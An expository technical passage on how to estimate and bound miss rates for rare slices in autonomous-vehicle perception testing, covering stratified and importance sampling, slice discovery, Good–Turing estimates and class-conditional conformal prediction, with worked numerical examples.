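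Selecting examples by how the system performed is especially risky. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this with chatbot conversations that users had rated. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples did not remove the error, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A vehicle developer could make a similar mistake by labelling mainly clips in which the car braked hard. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the selection was biased, unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

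Stratified sampling divides the data into groups and takes a chosen number of examples from each, so a rare slice gets enough by design. It can also make an average more precise. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) grouped images by the model's expected performance. In the best cases, this was ten times as efficient as simple random sampling for estimating overall accuracy.

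Importance sampling labels more of the cases that look likely to fail, then gives them less weight. In an invented example, a team has many clips that each contain a child, and in 10% of them a second detector disagrees with the one under test. The team labels 500 of these disputed clips and 500 of the others. Disputed clips are 10% of the pool but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Each of the others gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the detector misses 40 children in the disputed clips and one in the others, the estimated miss rate is:

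(40 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.98%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 4.1%. The single miss among the undisputed clips accounts for almost a fifth of the weighted estimate, so that estimate can be unstable if the second detector predicts poorly where misses occur.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratified sampling with importance sampling and tested the combination on six classification datasets. With 100 labels on a handwritten digit dataset, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On another digit dataset, importance sampling alone was better than the combination.

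These gains apply to estimating an error rate, but they may disappear when the aim is to show that the rate is very low. Suppose the detector in the example above missed no children in the 1,000 clips. With a random sample, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.30%. With the importance sample, only 500 clips represent the undisputed 90% of the pool, so the bound would be 0.54%. To get a tighter bound, the tester would have to assume that nearly all misses occur in disputed clips.

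### Simulation and redundant detectors

A simulator can produce any number of children, but the resulting bound on the miss rate applies only to simulated children. To connect it to real ones, a tester could recreate real scenes in the simulator and count how often the detector finds the simulated child but misses the real one. The real miss rate can't exceed the simulated miss rate plus the share of such cases. However, showing that this share is below 0.1% takes 2,995 real scenes, as many as showing directly that the real miss rate is below 0.1%. Simulation is still useful for finding failures and for testing situations too dangerous to stage.

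Redundancy could reduce the number of examples needed by much more. Suppose a vehicle has two detectors and misses a child only if both do. If their misses are independent, each detector can have a miss rate of up to 3.2% while the vehicle's miss rate stays at about 0.1%, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. Each detector then needs only about 115 examples with no misses, even with a Bonferroni correction for the two tests.

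Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks make independent errors. They trained networks to classify small images, using different training data, designs and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 3.2% of children would both miss a child about 1.9% of the time, 19 times the limit. To imitate different sensors, they also gave the networks different views of the same object. This reduced the correlation more but didn't make the errors independent. These were toy tasks, so the correlation between the errors of real camera and lidar detectors could be quite different. A developer who relies on independence has to measure it, which again requires examples of both detectors failing.

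### Borrowing strength from other slices

A tester who has only 25 children at night may also have hundreds of children by day and adults at night. Several statistical methods use such related slices to improve the estimate for a small one. Most of them combine the observed miss rate with a prediction based on the other slices:

estimate = γ × observed + (1 − γ) × predicted, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

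Here d is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and σ² measures how far slices typically differ from their predictions. Suppose the detector missed 5 of the 25 children at night, or 20%, while the prediction from the other slices is 10%. The sampling error is about 8 percentage points. If slices typically differ from their predictions by 4 points, γ is 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2, and the estimate is 12%. With more examples, d shrinks and the estimate moves towards the observed rate.

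Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to medical prediction models in *Model-based metrics* and found the largest improvements in the smallest groups. Their method models the scores the system gives to different kinds of patient. When that model was too simple, the method could do much worse than using each group's own data, although a check on held-out data revealed the problem.

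In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on the hospital records of 5,000 patients. The patients were divided into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. The paper's regression method made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower while keeping them reliable. A 20% reduction would otherwise require about 1.6 times as many patients. Miller's method produced even narrower intervals, but they contained the true value less often than they should have. For the false negative rate, the medical equivalent of a miss rate, Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the groups were still too small to show whether performance differed.

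Newer methods add an automatic prediction for every case, such as a score from another AI model. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) uses these predictions to correct each group's estimate, then pulls it towards the average of all groups. Kawano and colleagues tested a related method on language models. In the chatbot ratings, it cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least data. Achieving that with more data alone would take over four times as many labels. On a separate benchmark, they found that pooling the groups helped little by itself, and most of the gain came from the added predictions.

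These methods pull the estimates for unusual slices towards the rest, which is a drawback in a safety test. If the detector really misses 20% of children at night, an estimate of 12% hides part of the problem. The intervals can also be right 95% of the time on average over all slices but wrong more often for the unusual ones. It would be reasonable to use these estimates to decide where to collect more data, but to base the pass decision on the slice's own examples.

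### The same calculation in road miles

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to whole vehicles. With human drivers, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

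Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. At the time, Google's test vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release.

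Gottschalk and colleagues made a similar calculation for perception alone. Even under their most favourable assumptions, directly proving that perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Fleets have since driven much further than seemed practical in 2016. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter (*Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, El Español, 2026). At that rate, reaching 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

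However, a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing an improvement. Tests of more common events need even fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 crashes compared with an expected 203, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

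Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out everything known about a vehicle before it starts driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that this is unrealistic because developers take many precautions first. But if the calculation includes this earlier evidence, the conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a detector's miss rate is 0.1%, and thinks that it is 1% otherwise. After 300 examples with no misses, the tester should be 99.3% sure of the 0.1% rate. If the alternative were 0.2% instead of 1%, the same test would raise confidence only to 92.4%.

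Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. A developer can start collecting evidence even earlier by running new software in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data but doesn't control the vehicle. Herd and colleagues propose using such data to update their estimate for each situation. The developer can then let the software drive in each condition once there is enough evidence for that condition, provided that the software and road users' behavior change little between stages.

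Fleet mileage could provide enough examples even for rare slices. Suppose a fleet meets a wheelchair user once every 10,000 miles, an invented rate. Over 271 million miles, it would have about 27,000 encounters, enough to support a 0.1% upper limit on the miss rate if the detector missed no more than 18 of them. But those miles span many software releases. A release used for one quarter would have about 5,000 encounters, enough to support the same limit only if the detector missed no more than one. The developer would also need a record of the encounters besides the detector's own log.

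## Looking for slices nobody listed

A detector can meet the miss-rate limit in every listed slice and still fail badly in an unlisted one, even one that lies inside two slices that passed. In a hypothetical test set, cyclists and road users in low sun are separate slices, each with 5,000 objects and a miss-rate limit of 2%. Sixty cyclists in low sun belong to both slices, and the detector could miss all of them and still meet both limits because they make up only 1.2% of each slice.

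| Group | Objects | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists in other light | 4,940 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Other road users in low sun | 4,940 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Cyclists in low sun | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| **Listed slice:** all cyclists | 5,000 | 65 | 1.3% |
| **Listed slice:** all road users in low sun | 5,000 | 65 | 1.3% |

Both listed slices pass, with 95% upper bounds of about 1.6% on their miss rates, even though the detector misses two thirds of the cyclists in low sun. Those cyclists are 1.2% of all cyclists. Dividing the 1.6% bound for cyclists by that share, as in the previous section, gives more than 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out any miss rate for cyclists in low sun.

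The tester could add this overlap to the list, but 20 yes-or-no properties form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The list also can't include a property nobody thought to record.

### Hidden stratification

A well-known example of an unrecorded property is whether a chest X-ray shows a chest drain, the tube usually used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain.

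The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and scored the two groups separately. They used AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

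Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for a labelled class that contains unlabelled subsets on which the model performs differently. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Philip Koopman, describes a similar problem on the road. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, a slice few testers would have thought to list. The apparent cause was training data that included neither rain nor construction zones.

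The X-ray study compares three ways to find such subsets. Specialists can label the data more finely, but they will only include subsets they already know about. They can review the errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare pattern is easy to overlook. They can also use software to search for groups with unusually high error rates, a method researchers call slice discovery.

### Searching recorded attributes

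The simplest slice discovery methods need data that already have attributes such as weather, time of day and object size. Slice Finder, the system that *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* introduced, can train a decision tree, which splits the data again and again to separate errors from correct results. It can also search combinations of attributes. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a search of this second kind:

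1. Measure performance for each single attribute value, such as "night" or "rain".
2. Flag the values where performance is significantly worse.
3. Combine the remaining values in pairs, then in threes, starting with the most suspicious.
4. Skip any combination that lies inside a slice already flagged or one that is too small.

SliceLine, a 2021 system, makes the search faster with a different scoring rule. Either search could find the cyclists in low sun if the data include both properties and the minimum slice size is at most 60.

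A wide search also flags some slices by chance, so Slice Finder corrects for the number of tests. The correction and the minimum size are reasonable, but they make the rarest slices the hardest to flag. No such search would have found the chest drains, because the X-ray data did not record them.

### Clustering the errors

Other methods replace recorded attributes with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image so that similar images get similar numbers. *The Spotlight* (2021) looks for regions of the tested model's own embedding where many examples lie close together and errors are common. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. *Domino* groups images that have similar content and similar errors, then picks the closest phrase to each group from a large stock.

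LADDER, a more recent method, starts from the difference between the average embeddings of correctly and wrongly classified images in a class. According to *CASPER* (2026), it then retrieves sentences that describe this difference and treats images without the described attributes as a possible slice.

Clustering works only if the embedding separates the images the model gets wrong from the rest. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the chest X-rays. In the high-error cluster, 17% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them might well have spotted the pattern. On a set of bone X-rays, the model did much worse on degenerative joint disease than overall, but the disease was almost as common in the low-error cluster (8%) as in the high-error one (12%).

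*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a scanner records an image. An embedding may therefore carry little information about these differences, even when they still cause errors.

### Describing slices with language and vision models

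A cluster is little use if nobody can tell what its images have in common, and automatic descriptions can be nonsense. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes one that reads "a photo of setup by banana". Its method starts with the descriptions. A language model that can process images proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and possible values for each. It then tags every image with these values, and a search like the one above looks for combinations with poor results.

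On the cars and pedestrians in KITTI, this search found 4,808 weak slices for the detector YOLOv8 and 2,014 for Co-DINO. Many overlap, but no team could investigate thousands of slices one by one. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average across four detectors, so a tester can reuse slices found with one detector to test another. The overlap between detectors also suggests that running two side by side may give less protection than it seems to.

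*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole sentences instead of tags, because a tag such as "occluded" doesn't record what is hiding what. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves. Finding a slice this way can also help engineers repair it. When the researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on partly hidden bicycles, its AP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

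### How well the methods work

Researchers usually evaluate slice discovery on data with known weak slices. For each slice, Precision@10 is the share of a method's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the slice. The table gives results from Zhang and colleagues on Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds), NICO++ (objects in misleading contexts) and GESD (their own benchmark for object detection). The ranges for NICO++ cover three levels of difficulty.

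| Method | Approach | Waterbirds | NICO++ | GESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Clustering | 1.00 | 0.24–0.27 | Not tested |
| FACTS | Clustering | 1.00 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.28 |
| LADDER | Retrieved sentences | 0.86 | 0.32–0.54 | Not tested |
| HiBug2 | Tags | Not tested | Not tested | 0.63 |
| GH-ESD | Generated sentences | 1.00 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.73 |

A perfect score on Waterbirds is little evidence that a method will work on harder data. GESD is more realistic, but three experts defined its 21 detection slices after looking at the errors of several models. The researchers then replaced every prediction outside those slices with the correct answer. This makes the scoring unambiguous, but the benchmark can only measure how well a method rediscovers the slices those experts listed, not whether it finds any they missed.

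Much of GH-ESD's success also comes from the language model's general knowledge of what makes objects hard to detect. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on the data alone. When it relies on this knowledge, the method resembles asking an expert for a list of slices, as in the RISC protocol.

People also have to interpret the results correctly. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them to describe where an image-recognition model did badly. The researchers tested each description on other images that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object. The students were right 35% of the time with random errors and 73% of the time with groups from Domino, a clear improvement. With groups from another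 method, PlaneSpot, they were right 49% of the time, which was not significantly better than with random errors.

When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. The researchers suggest that the methods select the failures within a group. If a method shows 20 missed trains in snow, a student may conclude that the model fails on snow, even if it detected hundreds of other trains in snow. The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time.

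The study provides less evidence about rare slices, because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images for 44 of the 180 descriptions and had to leave those out. Still, it gives a good reason to treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it on new examples chosen without looking at the detector's results.

All these methods look for patterns among errors in data that somebody has collected and labelled, so no clustering method can find a weakness on overturned trailers if the data contain none. *The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none. Chen and colleagues try to predict other weak slices by swapping one tag in a known weak slice for a similar one. YOLOv8 did 64.6% worse than usual on the predicted slices, so the predictions were good, but somebody still had to find images of those slices to test them.

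### Estimating how much is still unseen

Although a tester can't list the unseen types of object, it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only two counts:

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. This works because, if we removed each observation in turn and compared it with the rest, f₁ of the n would have a type that appears nowhere else in the data. A share f₁/n of them would therefore have been new.

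Suppose a fleet records 50,000 encounters with unusual objects in a month, and reviewers sort them into 400 types, 150 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new type is 150 / 50,000, or 0.3%. If the fleet records another 50,000 encounters the next month, about 150 should involve types absent from the first month.

This depends on several assumptions:

- **The encounters are independent.** If 20 vehicles pass the same overturned trailer and each pass counts separately, the trailer no longer counts as a type seen once, and the estimate will be too low.
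- **Conditions stay the same.** An estimate from Phoenix doesn't apply to Boston in winter.
- **The fleet records the objects.** An object that the sensors or software missed can't appear in either count.
- **The types are suitable.** If reviewers used only "animal", "vehicle" and "debris", no type would appear just once, and the estimate would be zero.

The choice of types can completely change measured coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a database can cover 100% of its categories if they are "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split 14 activities in wearable motion sensor data into 78 types by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which increased the share of data belonging to types with few examples. With still finer types, about 95%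 of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give unseen types a probability of zero, so the 95% describes how thinly the data cover types already seen, not how much is missing.

A new type of object is also not necessarily dangerous, because the detector may handle most new objects well. The few it misses may be the ones that matter for safety.

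A related method estimates how much data a fleet needs before it has probably seen every type above a certain frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies it to motorway scenarios. For a single type that makes up 0.1% of encounters, 2,995 independent encounters give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Any number of rarer types can still be missing.

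### The heavy-tail argument

Very rare types would matter little if there were only a few. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows what happens if there are a great many. In his example, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise that turns up. The table compares his two cases, with a Good–Turing estimate added for each.

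| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| Share of surprises from unseen kinds (Good–Turing) | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

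In the second case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs make the vehicle only 1% better. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because its many rare events add up to a large share of the total. Both vehicles have the same number of surprises during the test, so the developer can't distinguish the two cases by counting surprises, but can do so with the Good–Turing estimate if reviewers sort the surprises into sensible kinds.

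The example assumes that each repair fixes one kind of surprise and no others. That seems too pessimistic for some objects, since a detector that learns to stop for a fallen mattress may also stop for a sofa. But Koopman argues in his later article that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be about to cross the road, while a construction worker holding a similar sign on a loose pole wants the vehicle to stay stopped. More examples of people, poles and stop signs would not necessarily teach the system the difference. He also warns that retraining may fail to fix even a known problem.

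Nobody knows how heavy the tail of unknown hazards is in real driving. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if it is heavy enough, finding enough of these hazards before release could cost more than any developer can afford.

### Benchmarks of unfamiliar objects

Another approach is to test how a detector responds to objects that were not in its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA* from three driving datasets. It has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes. Over 90% of the objects belong to classes that driving datasets usually leave out, such as dogs and strollers.

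The largest of the three datasets has about a million scenes. Software grouped the lidar points above the ground into objects, then discarded anything an existing detector recognised as a common object, as well as background such as buildings. This removed about 90% of the scenes, and people chose 1,057 from the rest.

The best standard detector had an average recall of only 12.8%. This shows that ordinary detectors can't cope with unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't mean they would miss 87% of obstacles in traffic. The detectors had not been trained on most of these classes, and the selection removed objects that another detector could already recognise. The selection also dropped small or distant objects and anything close to the ground, so a good score would not show that a detector finds low debris.

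*ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later contest that used CODA for a different purpose. Models described unusual scenes in words and suggested how to drive. The winner scored 13% higher than the organisers' specialised model. But in one of the three tasks, the model received a box around the object and only had to describe it, so the contest doesn't measure how often a detector would miss such objects.

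Newer results on similar benchmarks are much better. *CODE* (2026) reports 86.0% recall for unknown objects on a general benchmark, compared with 24.6% to 65.1% for three other methods. But the paper also cautions that the pretraining data for the large models behind such methods may have included common benchmark classes, in which case the "unknown" objects were not new to the models.

*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports a best AP of 95.2 on RoadAnomaly, where a system marks the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. At the threshold that catches 95% of those pixels, the system wrongly flags 2.1% of the others. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so even a system that found the object in all 60 could miss up to about 5% of such objects, by the zero-failure formula in the previous section. Scoring by pixel also gives large objects more weight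 than small ones.

Tracking unfamiliar objects is still much harder than tracking familiar ones. In one comparison in *NOVA* (2026), a 3D tracker scored 68.2 on classes from its training data and 23.0 on new ones.

These benchmarks are useful for comparing detectors, and a poor result is a clear warning. But their designers had to find and label every object in them, so a good result on dogs and strollers is only indirect evidence about objects nobody thought to include.

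### Limiting total failure without a list

A developer can put an upper limit on the total risk without knowing any of the slices. If the 2,995 examples with no misses from the previous section are a random sample of real driving, they put an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate for all slices together, listed or not. In Koopman's example, a billion miles of testing would measure the rate of one surprise per million miles quite precisely, even with 100,000 kinds of surprise. If that rate were acceptable, the developer could release the vehicle without finding the remaining kinds. Koopman writes that the aim was to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, never to catch them all. The safety standard ISO 21448 calls for statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic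 using Fleet Data* (2024).

This is a strong argument for including a random sample in any test plan, however good the slice list is. But the total has the limits described in earlier sections. A slice rarer than 0.1% could still fail completely, and the misses could be concentrated among the people a collision would hurt most. The bound also applies only to the software and conditions in the test. Koopman points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience.

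### Monitoring vehicles on the road

If testing misses a problem, the developer can find it only by monitoring the system after release. By then a failure may already have hurt someone, so monitoring is a last resort. It is also slow to detect the rarest events. At 50 million miles a quarter, roughly Waymo's recent rate, an unexpected event that happens once every 100 million miles would occur about twice a year, and one that happens once every 100 billion miles would occur about once in 500 years.

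Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants to handle surprises as they happen. This works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough information and time to give the right answer, which did not happen with the school bus in Austin in January 2026.

Koopman argues that developers should fix a problem the first time they see it, even if nobody was hurt. They should also record whether each incident is a new kind or a repeat. If most are repeats, fixing them one by one should make the vehicle much safer. If nearly all are new, developers would probably do better to lower speeds, narrow the ODD or improve general obstacle detection, since these measures can also help with problems nobody has seen yet.

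## Attaching a statistical guarantee to each class or group

Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, changes a system's output, whereas the tests described so far only measure it. Instead of one label for each object, the classifier gives a set of labels, such as {adult, child}, with a guaranteed probability of containing the true label. The developer chooses this probability, known as the conformal coverage. The guarantee works with any classifier, but it is usually an average over all objects, so it can hide low coverage for a rare class, just as an overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for that class.

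### How the method works

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled calibration examples that the classifier has never seen. Write α for the error rate the developer will accept and n for the number of calibration examples. The developer then:

1. gives each calibration example a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label
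2. sorts the scores from lowest to highest
3. takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold
4. builds a set for each new object from all the labels whose scores are at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives a person 60% for "adult", 30% for "child" and 10% for "cyclist", the set is {adult, child}.

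The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new object comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true label. A poor classifier gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are larger.

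### How 90% overall can leave out a rare class

Write pₛ for the prevalence of class s and cₛ for its conformal coverage. The overall figure is another weighted sum:

overall conformal coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₖcₖ

If wheelchair users are 0.1% of objects and their label never appears in a prediction set, conformal coverage still reaches 90% overall as long as it averages 90.1% across the other classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar medical case, in which a system for reading head scans suggests only common, mild conditions and never a brain haemorrhage.

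They also measured the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a target of 90%, the overall conformal coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so rarity probably doesn't explain the difference. A single threshold gives too little conformal coverage to any class that is hard to classify. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* that the standard method regularly exceeds its target on common classes and falls short on rare ones.

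### A separate threshold for each class

A developer can fix this directly by sorting the calibration examples by true label and computing a threshold for each class. To build a prediction set, the system compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold, so it doesn't need to know the true class in advance. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that the error rate in each class is then at most α. This method is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which can use any non-overlapping groups of data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar method that groups examples by their inputs instead of their labels, which a developer could use to set a threshold for each distance band.

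Separate thresholds also let the developer set a different error rate for each class, such as 1% for wheelchair users and 10% for traffic cones. The guarantee still holds when a class becomes more or less common. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) shows that the guarantee requires only that the examples within each class be interchangeable. A developer could therefore calibrate on recordings made near hospitals, where wheelchair users are common, provided those wheelchair users look like the ones the vehicle will encounter elsewhere.

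The difficulty is finding enough examples. The threshold for a class with n calibration examples is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), and this position exists only if:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

With fewer examples, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes the label. The guarantee still holds, but only because the system lists "wheelchair user" as a possibility for every object, including parked cars and traffic cones, so a planner can't use the label to identify wheelchair users.

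Even this minimum gives a weaker assurance than it seems to, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With the minimum number of examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score, which will be too low if none of the examples was particularly difficult. The probability that the true error rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ, the same formula as for a test with no misses.

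| Permitted error rate | Minimum examples per class | Chance that the true rate is higher | Examples needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 39% | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 37% | 2,995 |

(The last column assumes that the developer keeps the highest score as the threshold.) A developer who needs 95% confidence in one particular system therefore needs as many examples as for an ordinary test. Vovk points out that the two kinds of bound are very similar.

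The average can also hide large errors. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten calibration examples and a 90% coverage target has an 11% chance of true conformal coverage below 80%. Among 100 such classes, about 11 would fall below 80%.

The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes would come from only about 25 people if each person stayed in view for ten seconds. If each person counts as one example, the lowest error rate that 25 examples can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

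### Sharing examples between classes

One way to get more examples is to pool classes that are about equally difficult for the classifier. Ding and colleagues use part of the calibration data to summarise each class by its typical and high scores, then group classes with similar summaries. They use the rest to compute one threshold for each group. In tests on four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this method usually came closer to the target in each class than existing methods did.

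However, the guarantee applies to each group as a whole. It extends to every class within a group only if the classes' scores follow the same distribution, which nobody can check for a class with a handful of examples. Classes too rare to be grouped get the standard threshold, computed from all the data. The method therefore does least for the rarest classes, which often need the most help.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) instead changes the score by dividing the classifier's probability for each label by the prevalence of that class. Suppose a classifier gives an object a 90% probability of being an adult and 2% of being a wheelchair user, and these classes make up 20% and 0.1% of the data. The adjusted values are 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 and 0.02 / 0.001 = 20, so "wheelchair user" enters the set before "adult". This helps rare classes without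 making the sets much larger, but the guarantee still applies only to the overall average.

Their other method takes a weighted average of the standard threshold and the threshold for the class. A developer can adjust the weight to balance small sets against reliable results for each class. The guarantee is weaker, at 80% overall instead of 90%, although the method came close to 90% in practice.

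Liu and colleagues penalise common labels that the classifier ranks low, which leaves more room for rare ones. In one test on ImageNet, the gap between the group of common classes and the group of rare classes fell from 2.18 to 1.11, and the sets became slightly smaller. The gap between individual classes was harder to reduce, and an extended version of the method lowered it only from 19.0% to 15.9%. The guarantee covers only the overall average.

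### Guaranteeing the average over classes

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, guarantee something between the overall average and a result for every class. Macro-coverage is the macro-average of conformal coverage over the classes. Their method gives class k a weight wₖ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and divides it equally among the Nₖ calibration examples in that class. It then sets one threshold, such that scores at or below it carry a share 1 − α of the total weight. They prove that:

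macro-coverage ≥ 1 − α − max (wₖ / Nₖ)

The maximum is over the classes with at least one example. The proof swaps the new object with a calibration example from the same class, which moves at most wₖ/Nₖ of the total weight. To guarantee the full 1 − α, the developer subtracts this correction from α before computing the threshold.

The correction is often small. With 18 equally weighted classes, the rarest of which has 25 examples, it is 1 / (18 × 25), or 0.2 percentage points. If the rarest class had only one example, the correction would still be only 5.6 points. The method can therefore produce usable sets where separate thresholds can't, as tests on photographs of plants and animals show. The table gives the average number of labels per set at a target of 95%.

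| Dataset | Classes | Separate thresholds | Macro-coverage | Macro-coverage with prevalence-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | 330 | 263.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| iNaturalist | 857 | 826.9 | 30.2 | 19.6 |

With separate thresholds, a typical iNaturalist set excludes only about 30 of the 857 species. The other methods produce lists short enough for a person to check.

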